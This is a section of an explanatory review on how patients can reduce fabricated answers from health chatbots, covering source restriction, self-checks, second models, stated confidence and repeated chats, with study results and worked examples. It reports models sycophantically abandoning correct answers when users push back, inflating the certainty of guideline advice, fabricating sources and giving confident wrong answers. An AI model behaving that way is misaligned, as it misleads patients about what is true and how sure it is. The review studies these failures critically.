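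Other studies found similar results. In the radiology study, attaching the PDF raised adherence to 87% or more in every model. In the first neurology study, giving GPT-4o the guidelines raised its correct answers from 60% to 87% and cut the share of answers with made-up sources from 42% to 14%, which is still surprisingly high for a model that had the guidelines.

One possible remedy is to make the model cite a passage for every claim. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, tested this on 500 American medical exam questions with six open models, all much smaller than those behind the popular chatbots. For each question, their software picked five passages from medical textbooks, and one of the prompts told the model to justify each claim with a passage's identifier.

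The models only partly followed the strict prompt. Software that compared strings of characters found no support in the passages for 87% to 88% of the sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. These figures overstate the problem, because the software could flag a sentence that paraphrased the textbook. But Pawlik and Deniziak also found that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 sometimes answered from memory despite the lack of support, or cited passages that did not exist. They conclude that strict citation is the safest of their prompts. That may well be true, but a citation under this prompt does not guarantee that the model used the passage.

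Exact quotations are easier to check. *SafeLLM* (2026) prompts the model to copy full sentences verbatim from doctors' guidelines. A patient can do the same with a leaflet, then use the browser's search to look for the quoted sentence in the original. If the search doesn't find it, the model has changed the sentence or made it up.

### What restriction costs

A model that follows a restriction has to leave some questions unanswered. If the woman also has kidney disease and the leaflet doesn't mention it, the model should say that the leaflet doesn't cover her case. That is less satisfying than a confident answer from memory, but it is safer, and she can ask a pharmacist about what the leaflet leaves out. None of these studies reports how often restricted models declined to answer, or how often they should have. Some non-answers are failures. In the first neurology study, one system found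 the right guideline, said it "looks good" and never answered the question.

The model may also fail to receive information that is in the document. In the mouth cancer study, the software found the right passage for 92% of questions, so the model lacked it for the other 8%. In the textbook study, Command R, one of the models that followed instructions more closely, drew wrong conclusions from incomplete passages because it relied on them.

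Patients' own wording may make such misses more common. GPT-4o with the neurology guidelines correctly answered 92% of factual questions but 82% of questions that described a patient, probably because the descriptions shared fewer words with the guidelines. Patients also tend to describe their situation, and they use everyday language. For a single leaflet, pasting the full text avoids most of this problem.

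Trusted sources also go out of date. The German guideline dates from March 2021, and an answer that repeated it in 2026 would have scored full marks even if practice had changed. The cervical screening guideline that Eroğlu and Eroğlu named dates from 2019, and a 2023 update removed the minimum two-month wait before repeating an unsatisfactory test. A patient who names the old edition, or pastes in a PDF saved years ago, is asking for the old rule. Restricting a search to the publisher's site helps only if the search finds the newer page, and in the first neurology study, some systems merged old guidance with new.

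Finally, a model can misread a good source or leave out something important. In the same study, a system retrieved the right guideline but failed to mention that the treatment it recommended was off-label, meaning regulators had not approved the drug for that use. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* reports that GPT-5 followed the content of four colorectal guidelines closely but made their advice sound more certain than it was, much as GPT-5.4 changed "should be considered" to "is recommended" in the cardiology study. The wording improved when the researchers told GPT-5 to match the strength of each recommendation and the quality of its evidence. A patient could ask for the same, but reading the original sentence is a surer way to check whether a leaflet advises something or only allows it.

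## Asking the model to check its own answer

A patient with no leaflet to paste in can still ask the chatbot to check its own answer. The woman with the ibuprofen question could add "Think this through step by step" to her first message. Once she has an answer, she could ask "Are you sure?" or tell the chatbot to list its claims and check them one at a time. She could also paste the answer into a different chatbot and ask what is wrong with it.

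All of these self-checks assume that a model judges statements better than it writes them. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives this some support, since it implies that a model's error rate in judging statements is at most about half its error rate in writing them. But the formula assumes errors are picked at random, while a self-check has to catch errors that the same model has already rated as probable. If nothing in the training data counts against the nine-hour rule, the model has no more evidence against it the second time. The model also now receives its first answer as part of the input, and the most likely continuation often agrees with that answer.

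### Reasoning step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason before it answers. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest version by adding "Let's think step by step" to questions from Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical hallucinations. Some of its questions present a random answer as correct, offer no correct option or make no sense. Others give only a paper's PubMed ID and ask for its title. In the revised version of their paper, the added sentence reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

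Gemini 2.0's thinking version hallucinated least when it was also given Google results, but search helped DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less. These are the best results for any kind of self-check. But unlike patients' questions, many of the test questions were multiple choice, so the models could compare the options as they reasoned.

Step-by-step prompts did worse on longer material. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. With one prompt, the models had to extract the evidence and then answer. With another, they had to answer and then explain. Neither prompt consistently improved the answers.

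The most recent test of reasoning prompts measured the advice, not fabrication. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* (2026), Kopka and Feufel gave ten ChatGPT models 45 real descriptions of symptoms, ten times each, and asked them to choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. One prompt told the models to compare the case with typical ones and simulate carrying out their decision. Another, which is close to a self-check, told them to form an interpretation, look for details that didn't fit and consider alternatives.

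The share of correct advice rose from 63.3% with a plain prompt to 67.6% and 66.7% with the two other prompts. Most of the improvement came from cases where self-care was enough but the models otherwise tended to recommend seeing a doctor. The first prompt raised accuracy in 18 of the 45 cases but lowered it in 13, and neither prompt helped the newest models much. Accuracy for both versions of GPT-5.2, tested in February 2026, changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

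One possible reason is that newer chatbots often reason before they reply anyway, so asking them to check their answers adds little. Choosing the chatbot's "thinking" mode may help a patient more than typing the request, but it doesn't prevent fabrication either. About half of GPT-5.2's medical claims failed the *HalluHard* check, even with thinking mode and web search on.

A tidy list of steps also doesn't prove that an answer is correct. *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues' benchmark for medical reasoning models, tests separately whether a model's reasoning matches its answer and whether it matches the medical facts.

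### "Are you sure?"

A model asked "Are you sure?" may repeat an error, but it may also drop a correct answer. People mostly ask this when they doubt the answer, so a sycophantic model is likely to apologise and give a new one, whether or not the first was wrong. In the experiments by Ping and colleagues, models abandoned correct answers about 7% of the time when the user raised a specific false claim. "Are you sure?" puts less pressure on the model because it doesn't propose another answer, but it also gives the model no new information.

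In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested self-checking more carefully. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered multiple-choice questions from American medical exams (MedQA), Spanish specialist exams (HeadQA) and research abstracts (PubMedQA). Each model was then asked to review its own reasoning and answer for factual errors or logical flaws. It could accept its answer or write a new one, for up to ten rounds.

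| Questions | GPT-4o: before → after | Net change in right answers | GPT-4o mini: before → after | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | 87.8% → 88.8% | about +13 | 74.8% → 76.0% | about +15 |
| HeadQA (244) | 91.4% → 90.6% | −2 | 79.1% → 79.1% | 0 |
| PubMedQA (500) | 70.8% → 69.0% | −9 | 71.6% → 69.6% | −10 |

Across all 2,017 questions, GPT-4o gained about two right answers and GPT-4o mini about five. More rounds of checking didn't help. Accuracy usually settled after a few rounds, though GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MedQA went up and down.

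Zhan and colleagues report net accuracy rather than how many answers changed in each direction, but their figures imply some minimums. GPT-4o first got 146 of the 500 PubMedQA questions wrong. It accepted over 85% of its answers at the first check, so it revised fewer than 75. Even if it revised only wrong answers, it left more than 70 errors unchanged. It must also have changed at least nine right answers to wrong ones, since it ended up with nine fewer right answers. Both models are old, and a current model might do better at either task.

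### Errors fixed, errors missed and right answers spoiled

Asking a chatbot to check its answers can produce only a small net gain, because the check may spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 health questions right, and the patient asks for a check after every answer. At invented rates, if the check fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones, it fixes six and spoils four, raising the total from 80 to 82.

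| First answer | Model keeps it | Model changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | 76 still right | 4 spoiled |
| Wrong (20) | 14 errors missed | 6 errors fixed |

The chatbot now has 82 right answers instead of 80. In general, a check raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × f > a × s

where a is the share of answers that were right at first, f is the share of wrong answers that the check fixes and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. In the example, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 is greater than 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the patient gains two answers in 100. If the check spoiled 7% of right answers, the rate at which Ping and colleagues' models gave in to a false claim, almost all of the gain would disappear.

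A more accurate chatbot has more right answers to spoil and fewer errors to fix. If 95 of the 100 answers were right at first, the same check would fix one or two errors and spoil nearly five right answers. Asking "Are you sure?" after every answer could therefore make an accurate chatbot worse, unless it also spoils right answers at a much lower rate.

The patient sees only whether the answer changed. In the example, the model stands by 90 answers, of which 76 are right. That is 84%, compared with 80% before the check, so "Yes, I'm sure" should reassure her very little. Of the ten changed answers, six are right, so a change is a good reason to look the matter up rather than believe the second version.

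### Checking claims one at a time

A long answer can be mostly right but contain one invented rule. If a patient asks whether the whole answer is correct, the model may say yes because most of it is. Splitting the answer into claims at least makes the model judge that rule separately. *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (2023) describes an early, related method that has a model write out background knowledge for a medical question and then assesses whether that knowledge is factual.

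Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, tried a version of self-checking that a patient could use. Elwyn is the physician whose blog recommends asking "How sure are you about this?", and Davoren is a patient author who has had acne treatment. They imagined a 23-year-old woman who takes "acne capsules", thinks she might be pregnant and asks what to do.

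Two models were first used to suggest what else the woman should mention. The suggestions from GPT-4o, tested in September 2024, included details of her acne medicine. Those details were crucial because the medicine was isotretinoin, a retinoid that can seriously harm a fetus. The suggestions from OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model tested in January 2025, covered a missed period, a pregnancy test and contraception, but not the medicine. The woman then named the drug and asked again.

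GPT-4o's new answer was checked with two prompts, one asking whether it was true and the other asking for contradictions. Three pharmacists also checked it by hand and found 16 claims, rating 13 true and three mostly true. GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM each found 13 claims and rated all of them true, which Ryan and colleagues report as 86% agreement with the pharmacists.

That figure is weak evidence that the models can detect fabrication. The answer contained none, so both models did well by approving everything. But the answer did contain a dangerous contradiction. Early on it told the woman to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, and at the end it told her to stop at once, as the pharmacists thought she should. The check for contradictions missed this and instead suggested more sensitive pregnancy tests, safer acne treatments, mental health support and follow-up monitoring.

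The models did much better on 20 separate statements, half of which were false (for example, "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness"). GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20. OpenBioLLM agreed on 19, rejecting a true statement about giving an antihistamine to young children. This is encouraging for claim-by-claim checking, but these were short statements about drugs that standard references cover. The false statements were also not the models' own errors, which a self-check needs to catch.

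The redrafting step may be the more useful part for patients. People in the Oxford experiment often left out information that the chatbot needed, and here one extra question brought out the most important fact. The question improved the answer but did not reduce fabrication, and the evidence comes from a single scenario. Still, "What else would you need to know?" is easy to type and doesn't require the patient to suspect an error.

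*Med-HEAL* has better evidence that a model can correct its own mistakes, though under more favourable conditions. The model answered a question about a discharge summary, then looked for the most serious error in its answer. If it found one, it received a corrected example from a similar case and wrote a new answer. It then compared the two versions and kept the original if the new answer seemed to have more errors.

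DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.9%. The other four models gained between 1.2 and 2.3 percentage points, and two of those gains could be due to chance. BioMistral, a model with further training in medicine, often produced unrelated medical facts when told to find its own mistake. The smaller gains are also uncertain because GPT-4o graded the answers, and Liao and colleagues corrected its grades using only 100 human-checked answers.

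The models in this study had the discharge summary throughout, so they could check the answer against it. A patient who asks about ibuprofen from memory gives the model no text to check against. The study also measured accuracy, and most of the errors it collected were factual mistakes or incomplete reasoning about the notes. Only 5% involved a fabricated source.

A patient can bring in outside evidence by asking the chatbot to search the web for each claim. Ryan and colleagues describe a similar system, in which one model writes up to five questions about a statement and answers them from its training and a web search. Another model then uses the answers to judge the statement. They also cite an earlier study in which models' accuracy at checking public health statements ranged from 66% to 90%, depending on the prompt and on whether the models had relevant documents. For the woman with back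 pain, "Search for a source on whether spacing the two drugs makes them safe" is therefore a better request than "Check your answer", because it gives the model something to compare the rule with, though she still has to open the page it finds.

### Asking a second model

A second chatbot may not make the same errors as the first, and its check isn't influenced by an earlier answer of its own. But it can help only if it detects errors, and the main test of this with patients' questions had discouraging results.

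In *MEDHALU* (2026), Agarwal, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a set of 2,077 health questions with correct answers and told it to write plausible but wrong answers, leaving about a quarter of the set free of hallucinations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 then judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. Thirty people with a medical background and 30 without did the same on a sample of 500.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, with recall, the share of false answers that the judge flags. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for false answers and the equivalent score for sound ones. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that called every answer false would be right 74% of the time here but score only about 0.43, because its F1 for sound answers would be 0.

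| Source of the questions | Medical experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA: written by medical experts | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| MedicationQA: the public's questions about drugs | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| LiveQA: the public's longer health questions | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Overall, as reported | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Overall, GPT-4 was no better than people with no medical training. It did slightly better than laypeople on the LiveQA questions, which are probably the closest to what patients type, but even the experts did badly on these. Using a different model from the one that wrote the false answers made almost no difference, as GPT-3.5 scored 0.56, 0.55 and 0.52 on the three sets.

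The experts had an advantage because they could consult sites such as the NHS's, while the models relied on their training. When Agarwal and colleagues added the experts' reasoning to the prompt, GPT-4's scores rose by five to seven points on each set. As in *Med-HEAL*, the model did better when it had material from outside its training to compare the answer against. Patients won't have an expert's reasoning to add to the prompt, but they may have a leaflet they can paste in.

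These scores may not apply to today's chatbots because all three models are several generations old. Errors written on demand may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make by accident. Puzzlingly, the paper reports that the experts agreed almost perfectly with the intended labels but were only 59% to 81% accurate in the detection test.

Even a newer checking model can raise many false alarms, as one did in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues. A patient who believed every objection from a second chatbot would reject much sound advice. The wording of her request probably matters too, since GPT-4.1 often flagged correct sentences when researchers told it to find errors in medical texts. Asking "Is anything here wrong or unsupported, or is it fine?" is safer than saying "Find the mistakes".

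The woman could also ask the second chatbot her neutral question without showing it the first one's answer, then compare the two answers. Pasting in the first answer would include the nine-hour rule, which the second model may accept as it would any other false premise. None of these studies tested this comparison, but it takes little effort. If only one chatbot mentions nine hours, she knows to ask the pharmacist about that claim. She should still ask if both mention it, because the two models were trained on much of the same text and may repeat the same mistake.

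## Asking the model how confident it is

The woman with the ibuprofen question could also ask the chatbot, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" Asking doesn't by itself remove a fabrication, because the nine-hour rule stays on her screen whatever number the chatbot gives. The number helps only if the model states lower confidence for fabricated answers than for sound ones and she acts on the difference, for example by taking any answer below 90% to a pharmacist.

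### What the number has to do

Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those answers that were right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence. The sum runs over all the bins. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, all ten fall in one bin and the ECE is (10/10) × |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3.

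A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help a patient tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence for every answer has an ECE of 0. The AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

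Suppose a patient asks 100 questions and 20 of the answers are fabricated. She keeps only the 85 answers for which the model states at least 90% confidence, and 15 of those are fabricated. At these invented rates, her fabrication rate falls from 20% to about 18%, and 15 questions go unanswered. Of the 15 answers she set aside, ten were sound and five, or a third, were fabricated. In this example, low stated confidence is therefore more useful as a warning than high stated confidence is as reassurance.

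### Right and wrong answers get similar numbers

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes one study that found several models highly overconfident and another that got fairly well-calibrated confidence estimates with simple prompts. Medical studies since then mostly support the finding of overconfidence.

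Omar, who led the warning-line experiment, also ran one of the larger tests. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 medical licensing exam questions and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for 1,965 versions in all. On average, the models stated 76.1% confidence when right and 74.4% when wrong. A more recent test, *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to look for a type of heart attack in heart tracings and found gaps in confidence just as small.

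| Test | Model | Stated confidence when right | When wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exams | Average of 12 models | 76.1% | 74.4% | 1.7 points |
| Licensing exams | Llama 3 70B | 59.5% | 53.6% | 5.9 points |
| Licensing exams | GPT-4o | 64.4% | 59.0% | 5.4 points |
| Licensing exams | Qwen2 7B | 74.5% | 76.4% | −1.9 points |
| Heart tracings | ChatGPT | 75.1% | 72.7% | 2.4 points |
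| Heart tracings | Gemini | 93.9% | 92.7% | 1.2 points |

Several of these gaps are statistically significant, but a patient sees one number at a time. If ChatGPT gives a confidence of 74%, she can't tell which group the answer belongs to.

Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, tested 48 models from 2024 or earlier on 300 specialist exam questions. Every model's average confidence was higher than its average accuracy, and confidence hardly fell on the questions that human candidates found hardest. The best AUROC was 0.63, for o1-mini. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest accuracy (82%) and the best calibration (ECE 0.10), but its AUROC was only 0.58, which means its confidence scores were nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

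The confidence a model reports also depends on how the user asks for it. GPT-4o answered about 74% of the questions correctly in both studies. Its average confidence was 8.9 out of 10 in the gastroenterology study but only 63% in the licensing-exam study, where the models had to divide 100% among the four options. The questions also differed between the studies, but the gap is large for the same model at the same accuracy.

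Other parts of the prompt can raise the model's stated confidence. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for Accuracy and Confidence Elicitation in Medical LLMs* (Naderi, Atf and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 combinations of model, prompt style, temperature and confidence scale on Persian medical board questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but also led to overconfidence, and emotional prompts inflated confidence further. A patient who adds "Think this through step by step" should therefore not take a higher number as evidence that the reasoning worked. A patient who tells the chatbot how frightened she is may also inflate its confidence, although the study used exam questions rather than patients' messages.

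### Keeping only the confident answers

*Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nursing licence exam, gives enough detail to redo the filtering example with real counts. Four systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, each answered 237 questions and rated their confidence out of 10.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 920 | 206 | 22% |
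| Below 8 | 28 | 18 | 64% |
| All | 948 | 224 | 24% |

Keeping only the answers that the models rated 8 or more would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point. Nearly two thirds of the lower-rated answers were wrong, but the models rated only 3% of answers that low, so 206 of the 224 errors would have remained.

These were multiple-choice questions, and a wrong choice isn't the same as a fabrication. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, came closer to what patients do. They took 200 real radiology reports and had GPT-4o write ten patient questions about each, such as where exactly a finding is in the body. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question with and without the patient's age, sex, race and insurance, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Another model graded all 12,000 answers, and radiologists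 checked a tenth of the grades.

An answer failed if it was incomplete, ambiguous or wrong. Some wrong answers described findings that weren't in the report. In one case, the report mentioned no relevant change, but once the model had the patient's age, it described a rib fracture, "especially at age 87".

| Model | Failed, all answers | Failed, answers rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1% | 16.1% |
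| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The filter had almost no effect because the models rated almost all of their answers 8 or higher. Grok gave the maximum rating to 69% of its answers. Of the 146 answers with clinically significant errors, 129 (88%) were rated 8 or higher.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a partial exception. It rated its confidence below 8 for 10 of its 26 serious errors, though the reported rates imply that it did so for only about 3% of all its answers. As in the nursing exam, low ratings were rare but worth acting on.

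### Newer models

Calibration has improved. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 questions from Indian medical exams. After each answer, they sent the question and answer back and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, much as a patient would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, about half of GPT-4o's 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but had a higher ECE (0.094) because it was overconfident.

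High accuracy makes a low ECE easier to achieve, so these figures are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, so if it had stated 95% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been about 0.04. Boie and colleagues also argue that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. That doesn't follow, because ECE also counts underconfidence, and a model can be off by ten points at any level of confidence.

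Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from the same source in *When Confidence Fails*. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were overconfident. Adding a caution that clinical details might be missing, which resembles a warning line, barely changed accuracy. When the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", some models still chose one of the wrong options with high confidence. Of the exam studies' results, this is the closest to fabrication, because the models had an explicit way to decline and still chose a false answer.

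A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested the diagnosis of blistering diseases of the mouth and found an ECE of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3, the reverse of the order that Boie and colleagues found for older versions. In the study by Boie and colleagues, calibration also varied by specialty, from an average ECE of 0.041 for skin questions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

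The newest evidence comes from outside medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave current models 102 questions about charts and tables. Stated confidence averaged about 98% for both GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6 was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6, but its stated confidence averaged only 89%. So a patient can't tell which of two chatbots is more accurate by asking each how sure it is.

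Most of these tests used questions with short, definite answers, which patients' questions often lack. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested open-source models on questions about medical images and found that they were more overconfident on open-ended questions than on closed ones, such as yes-or-no questions. The exam results may therefore make stated confidence look more useful than it would be to a patient.

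### Confident fabrications

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) shows that models often make things up without being unsure, so the problem is not only that they report their uncertainty badly. The researchers asked small open models trivia questions six times each and kept the questions that a model got right every time. When they asked those questions again inside ordinary-sounding prompts, the models got roughly 4% to 11% of them wrong. In a related test, Llama 3.1 first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

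Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability that the model gave to the first word or word fragment of its answer, or by how far several sampled answers agreed in meaning, rather than by asking the model for a number. Depending on the model and the measure, 9% to 43% of the errors were made with high certainty, even though the same model had given the right answer six times out of six. The extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot seemed to make this worse. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 before that training, and about a fifth had at least 0.9 after it.

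The study tested small models on trivia and left out questions the models could never answer, which probably include most of the questions about rare drugs that lead models to invent rules. But it suggests a limit to any precaution based on confidence. If a model assigns a high probability to a false answer, even an accurate report of that probability would be a high number.

### Doubt in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". A hedge can apply to a single claim, whereas a percentage usually covers the whole answer. Sánchez describes a case in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of figures with invented explanations, so no single percentage would have fit both. "Which part of this are you least sure of, and why?" is therefore a better question than "How sure are you?"

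*MetaFaith* (2025) includes prompts along these lines. One tells the model to identify the source of its uncertainty, such as a lack of knowledge, an ambiguous question or missing context, before it words the answer. The medical studies above tested numerical confidence ratings, so they don't show whether a model would hedge the claims it fabricated.

Missing context matters especially in health questions. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. An unreliable chatbot diagnoses appendicitis with 98% confidence, then changes its diagnosis when the patient mentions diarrhoea. A better one asks about diarrhoea first, gives its confidence as 60%, and raises it to 90% only after the patient says that the whole family fell ill after the same lunch.

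Ren and colleagues gave models between 1% and 100% of the information about each of 583 cases and compared 27 ways of measuring confidence in the diagnosis. None worked reliably across all three sets of cases, but their own method did better. It looks up the typical symptoms of the suspected disease and has the model list which the patient has, which are missing and which contradict the diagnosis. A patient can't run that system, but besides asking what other information the model needs, she can ask "What in my description doesn't fit this diagnosis?" The reply at least gives her something to check, though Ren and colleagues did not measure whether their method reduces fabrication.

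### How readers respond to doubt

Even when a chatbot is right to express doubt, this helps only if the reader takes it into account. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others as evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on a chatbot's answers when it expresses uncertainty.

In a small pilot, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park showed six adults a chatbot's answers to obscure trivia questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and each linked to a source that was either relevant or plainly unrelated. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer included the hedge and 30% when it didn't. The hedge lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% for answers with unrelated sources, and from 63% to 57% for answers with relevant ones.

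Six participants are far too few to establish that doubt prompts people to check, though the idea makes sense. The figures also look odd, because they imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated link but only about 60% of those with a relevant one, although they had no way of knowing which was which. The researchers also decided where the hedge appeared, so the pilot doesn't show what happens when a chatbot hedges on the wrong answers. If hedges prompt checking, people may not check a fabrication that the chatbot states confidently.

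### Asking again in a fresh chat

A patient can also estimate a chatbot's confidence by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. The idea is that a guess tends to change between attempts, while a well-documented fact tends to stay the same. DeepSeek, for example, gave three different birthdays for one person. Each attempt needs a new chat, with any memory feature off, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

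*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that in earlier medical research this kind of comparison beat other ways of estimating uncertainty. But in its own tests, agreement between answers also overstated accuracy, even for reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Ren and colleagues likewise found such methods unstable on medical cases. *HACK* suggests this may be partly because rewording a question is least likely to expose the errors a model makes most confidently. When Simhi and colleagues compared a model's errors under two styles of prompt, 13% to 41% of the confident ones appeared under both, compared with 4% to 14% for errors picked at random.

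Suppose 100 answers each contain one important claim, and 20 of those claims are fabricated. Of the 20, 14 are guesses that tend to change from chat to chat, and six are errors that tend to recur. The patient asks each question in two more chats and keeps only the claims that appear all three times.

| Claim | In the first answers | Chance of appearing in each new chat | Left after two new chats |
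|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 95% | 72 |
| Fabricated, unstable | 14 | 30% | 1 |
| Fabricated, stable | 6 | 90% | 5 |

She keeps 78 claims, of which six are fabricated, so the rate falls from 20% to about 8%. That is much better than the drop to 18% in the earlier example, but nearly all the remaining fabrications are stable, so more chats would remove few of them. She also discards eight sound claims. If most fabrications were stable, the method would achieve very little, and the medical studies don't show how many are.

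The woman with back pain can do this by pasting her neutral question into three new chats. She should compare the specific claims rather than the tone, since three answers can all sound cautious and still give different rules. If one answer gives nine hours, another gives four and the third doesn't mention a gap, she has good reason not to believe any of them. If all three give nine hours, the chatbot could still be repeating the same error, so she needs to ask the pharmacist either way.

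## How often ordinary users take these precautions

Even an effective precaution prevents little fabrication if few people use it. *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of what ordinary people type. About one person in 14 in the study asked for references.

### A count of ordinary prompts

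In November 2024, Xue and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 937 US adults and randomly assigned each person one of six topics. Two were about health (the COVID-19 booster and artificial sweeteners), two about science (climate change and microplastics) and two about policy (immigration and highways). Participants had to imagine that their neighbours were discussing the topic and use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to find something useful to contribute. They had to send at least five messages and submit a link to the conversation. The instructions included no advice on prompting.

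After discarding broken links and irrelevant chats, Xue and colleagues were left with 747 conversations containing 4,154 prompts. They had ChatGPT sort the prompts into eight strategies, and three trained coders checked about a fifth of its labels.

| Strategy | People (of 747) | Prompts (of 4,154) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving context | 75 (10.0%) | 87 (2.1%) |
| Asking for references | 54 (7.2%) | 68 (1.6%) |
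| Specifying a style | 46 (6.2%) | 54 (1.3%) |
| Specifying a length | 22 (2.9%) | 23 (0.6%) |
| Asking for steps | 9 (1.2%) | 11 (0.3%) |
| Assigning a persona | 5 (0.7%) | 8 (0.2%) |
| Giving an example | 3 (0.4%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| Marking off parts of the prompt | 3 (0.4%) | 3 (0.1%) |

In all, 179 of the 747 people with usable conversations (24%) used at least one strategy. Xue and colleagues report this as 19.1% because they divide by all 937 participants, including the 190 whose conversations they could not use. The 7.2% who asked for references is a share of the 747.

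Of the eight strategies, only asking for references clearly matches one of the six precautions, and the 7.2% probably overstates how common that precaution is. The category also covered requests for statistics, links and resources, such as "What about some resources for people if they want to help?" Someone who asks that is looking for further information, not checking whether the model made something up. The study had no category for warning lines, self-checks or stated confidence, so it can't show how common those are.

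The task also differed from a patient's, because participants were collecting talking points and had no treatment decision to make. A person with a worrying symptom might take more care, or might be too anxious to think about prompting. Participants had to send at least five messages, so they had more chances to ask for references than people have in many real conversations. The health topics don't seem to have been unusual, since people assigned to them made about as many content-related requests (for references, steps or a persona) as those assigned to science topics.

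Conversations with more content-related requests, most of which were for references, did not have noticeably more links per answer than the others. This is a crude test of whether asking for references produces more links, because Xue and colleagues averaged the links over the whole conversation and did not count references without a link. But the result fits the earlier finding that chatbots do not always search the web when asked for sources.

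### Who asks

In Xue and colleagues' statistical model, people used about 17% more strategies for each step up a six-level education scale, and about 11% fewer for each step towards the Republican end of a seven-point party scale. People who thought they knew the topic well also used fewer. Xue and colleagues suggest that these people had less reason to look for information, but a patient who is sure of a false premise might skip precautions for the same reason.

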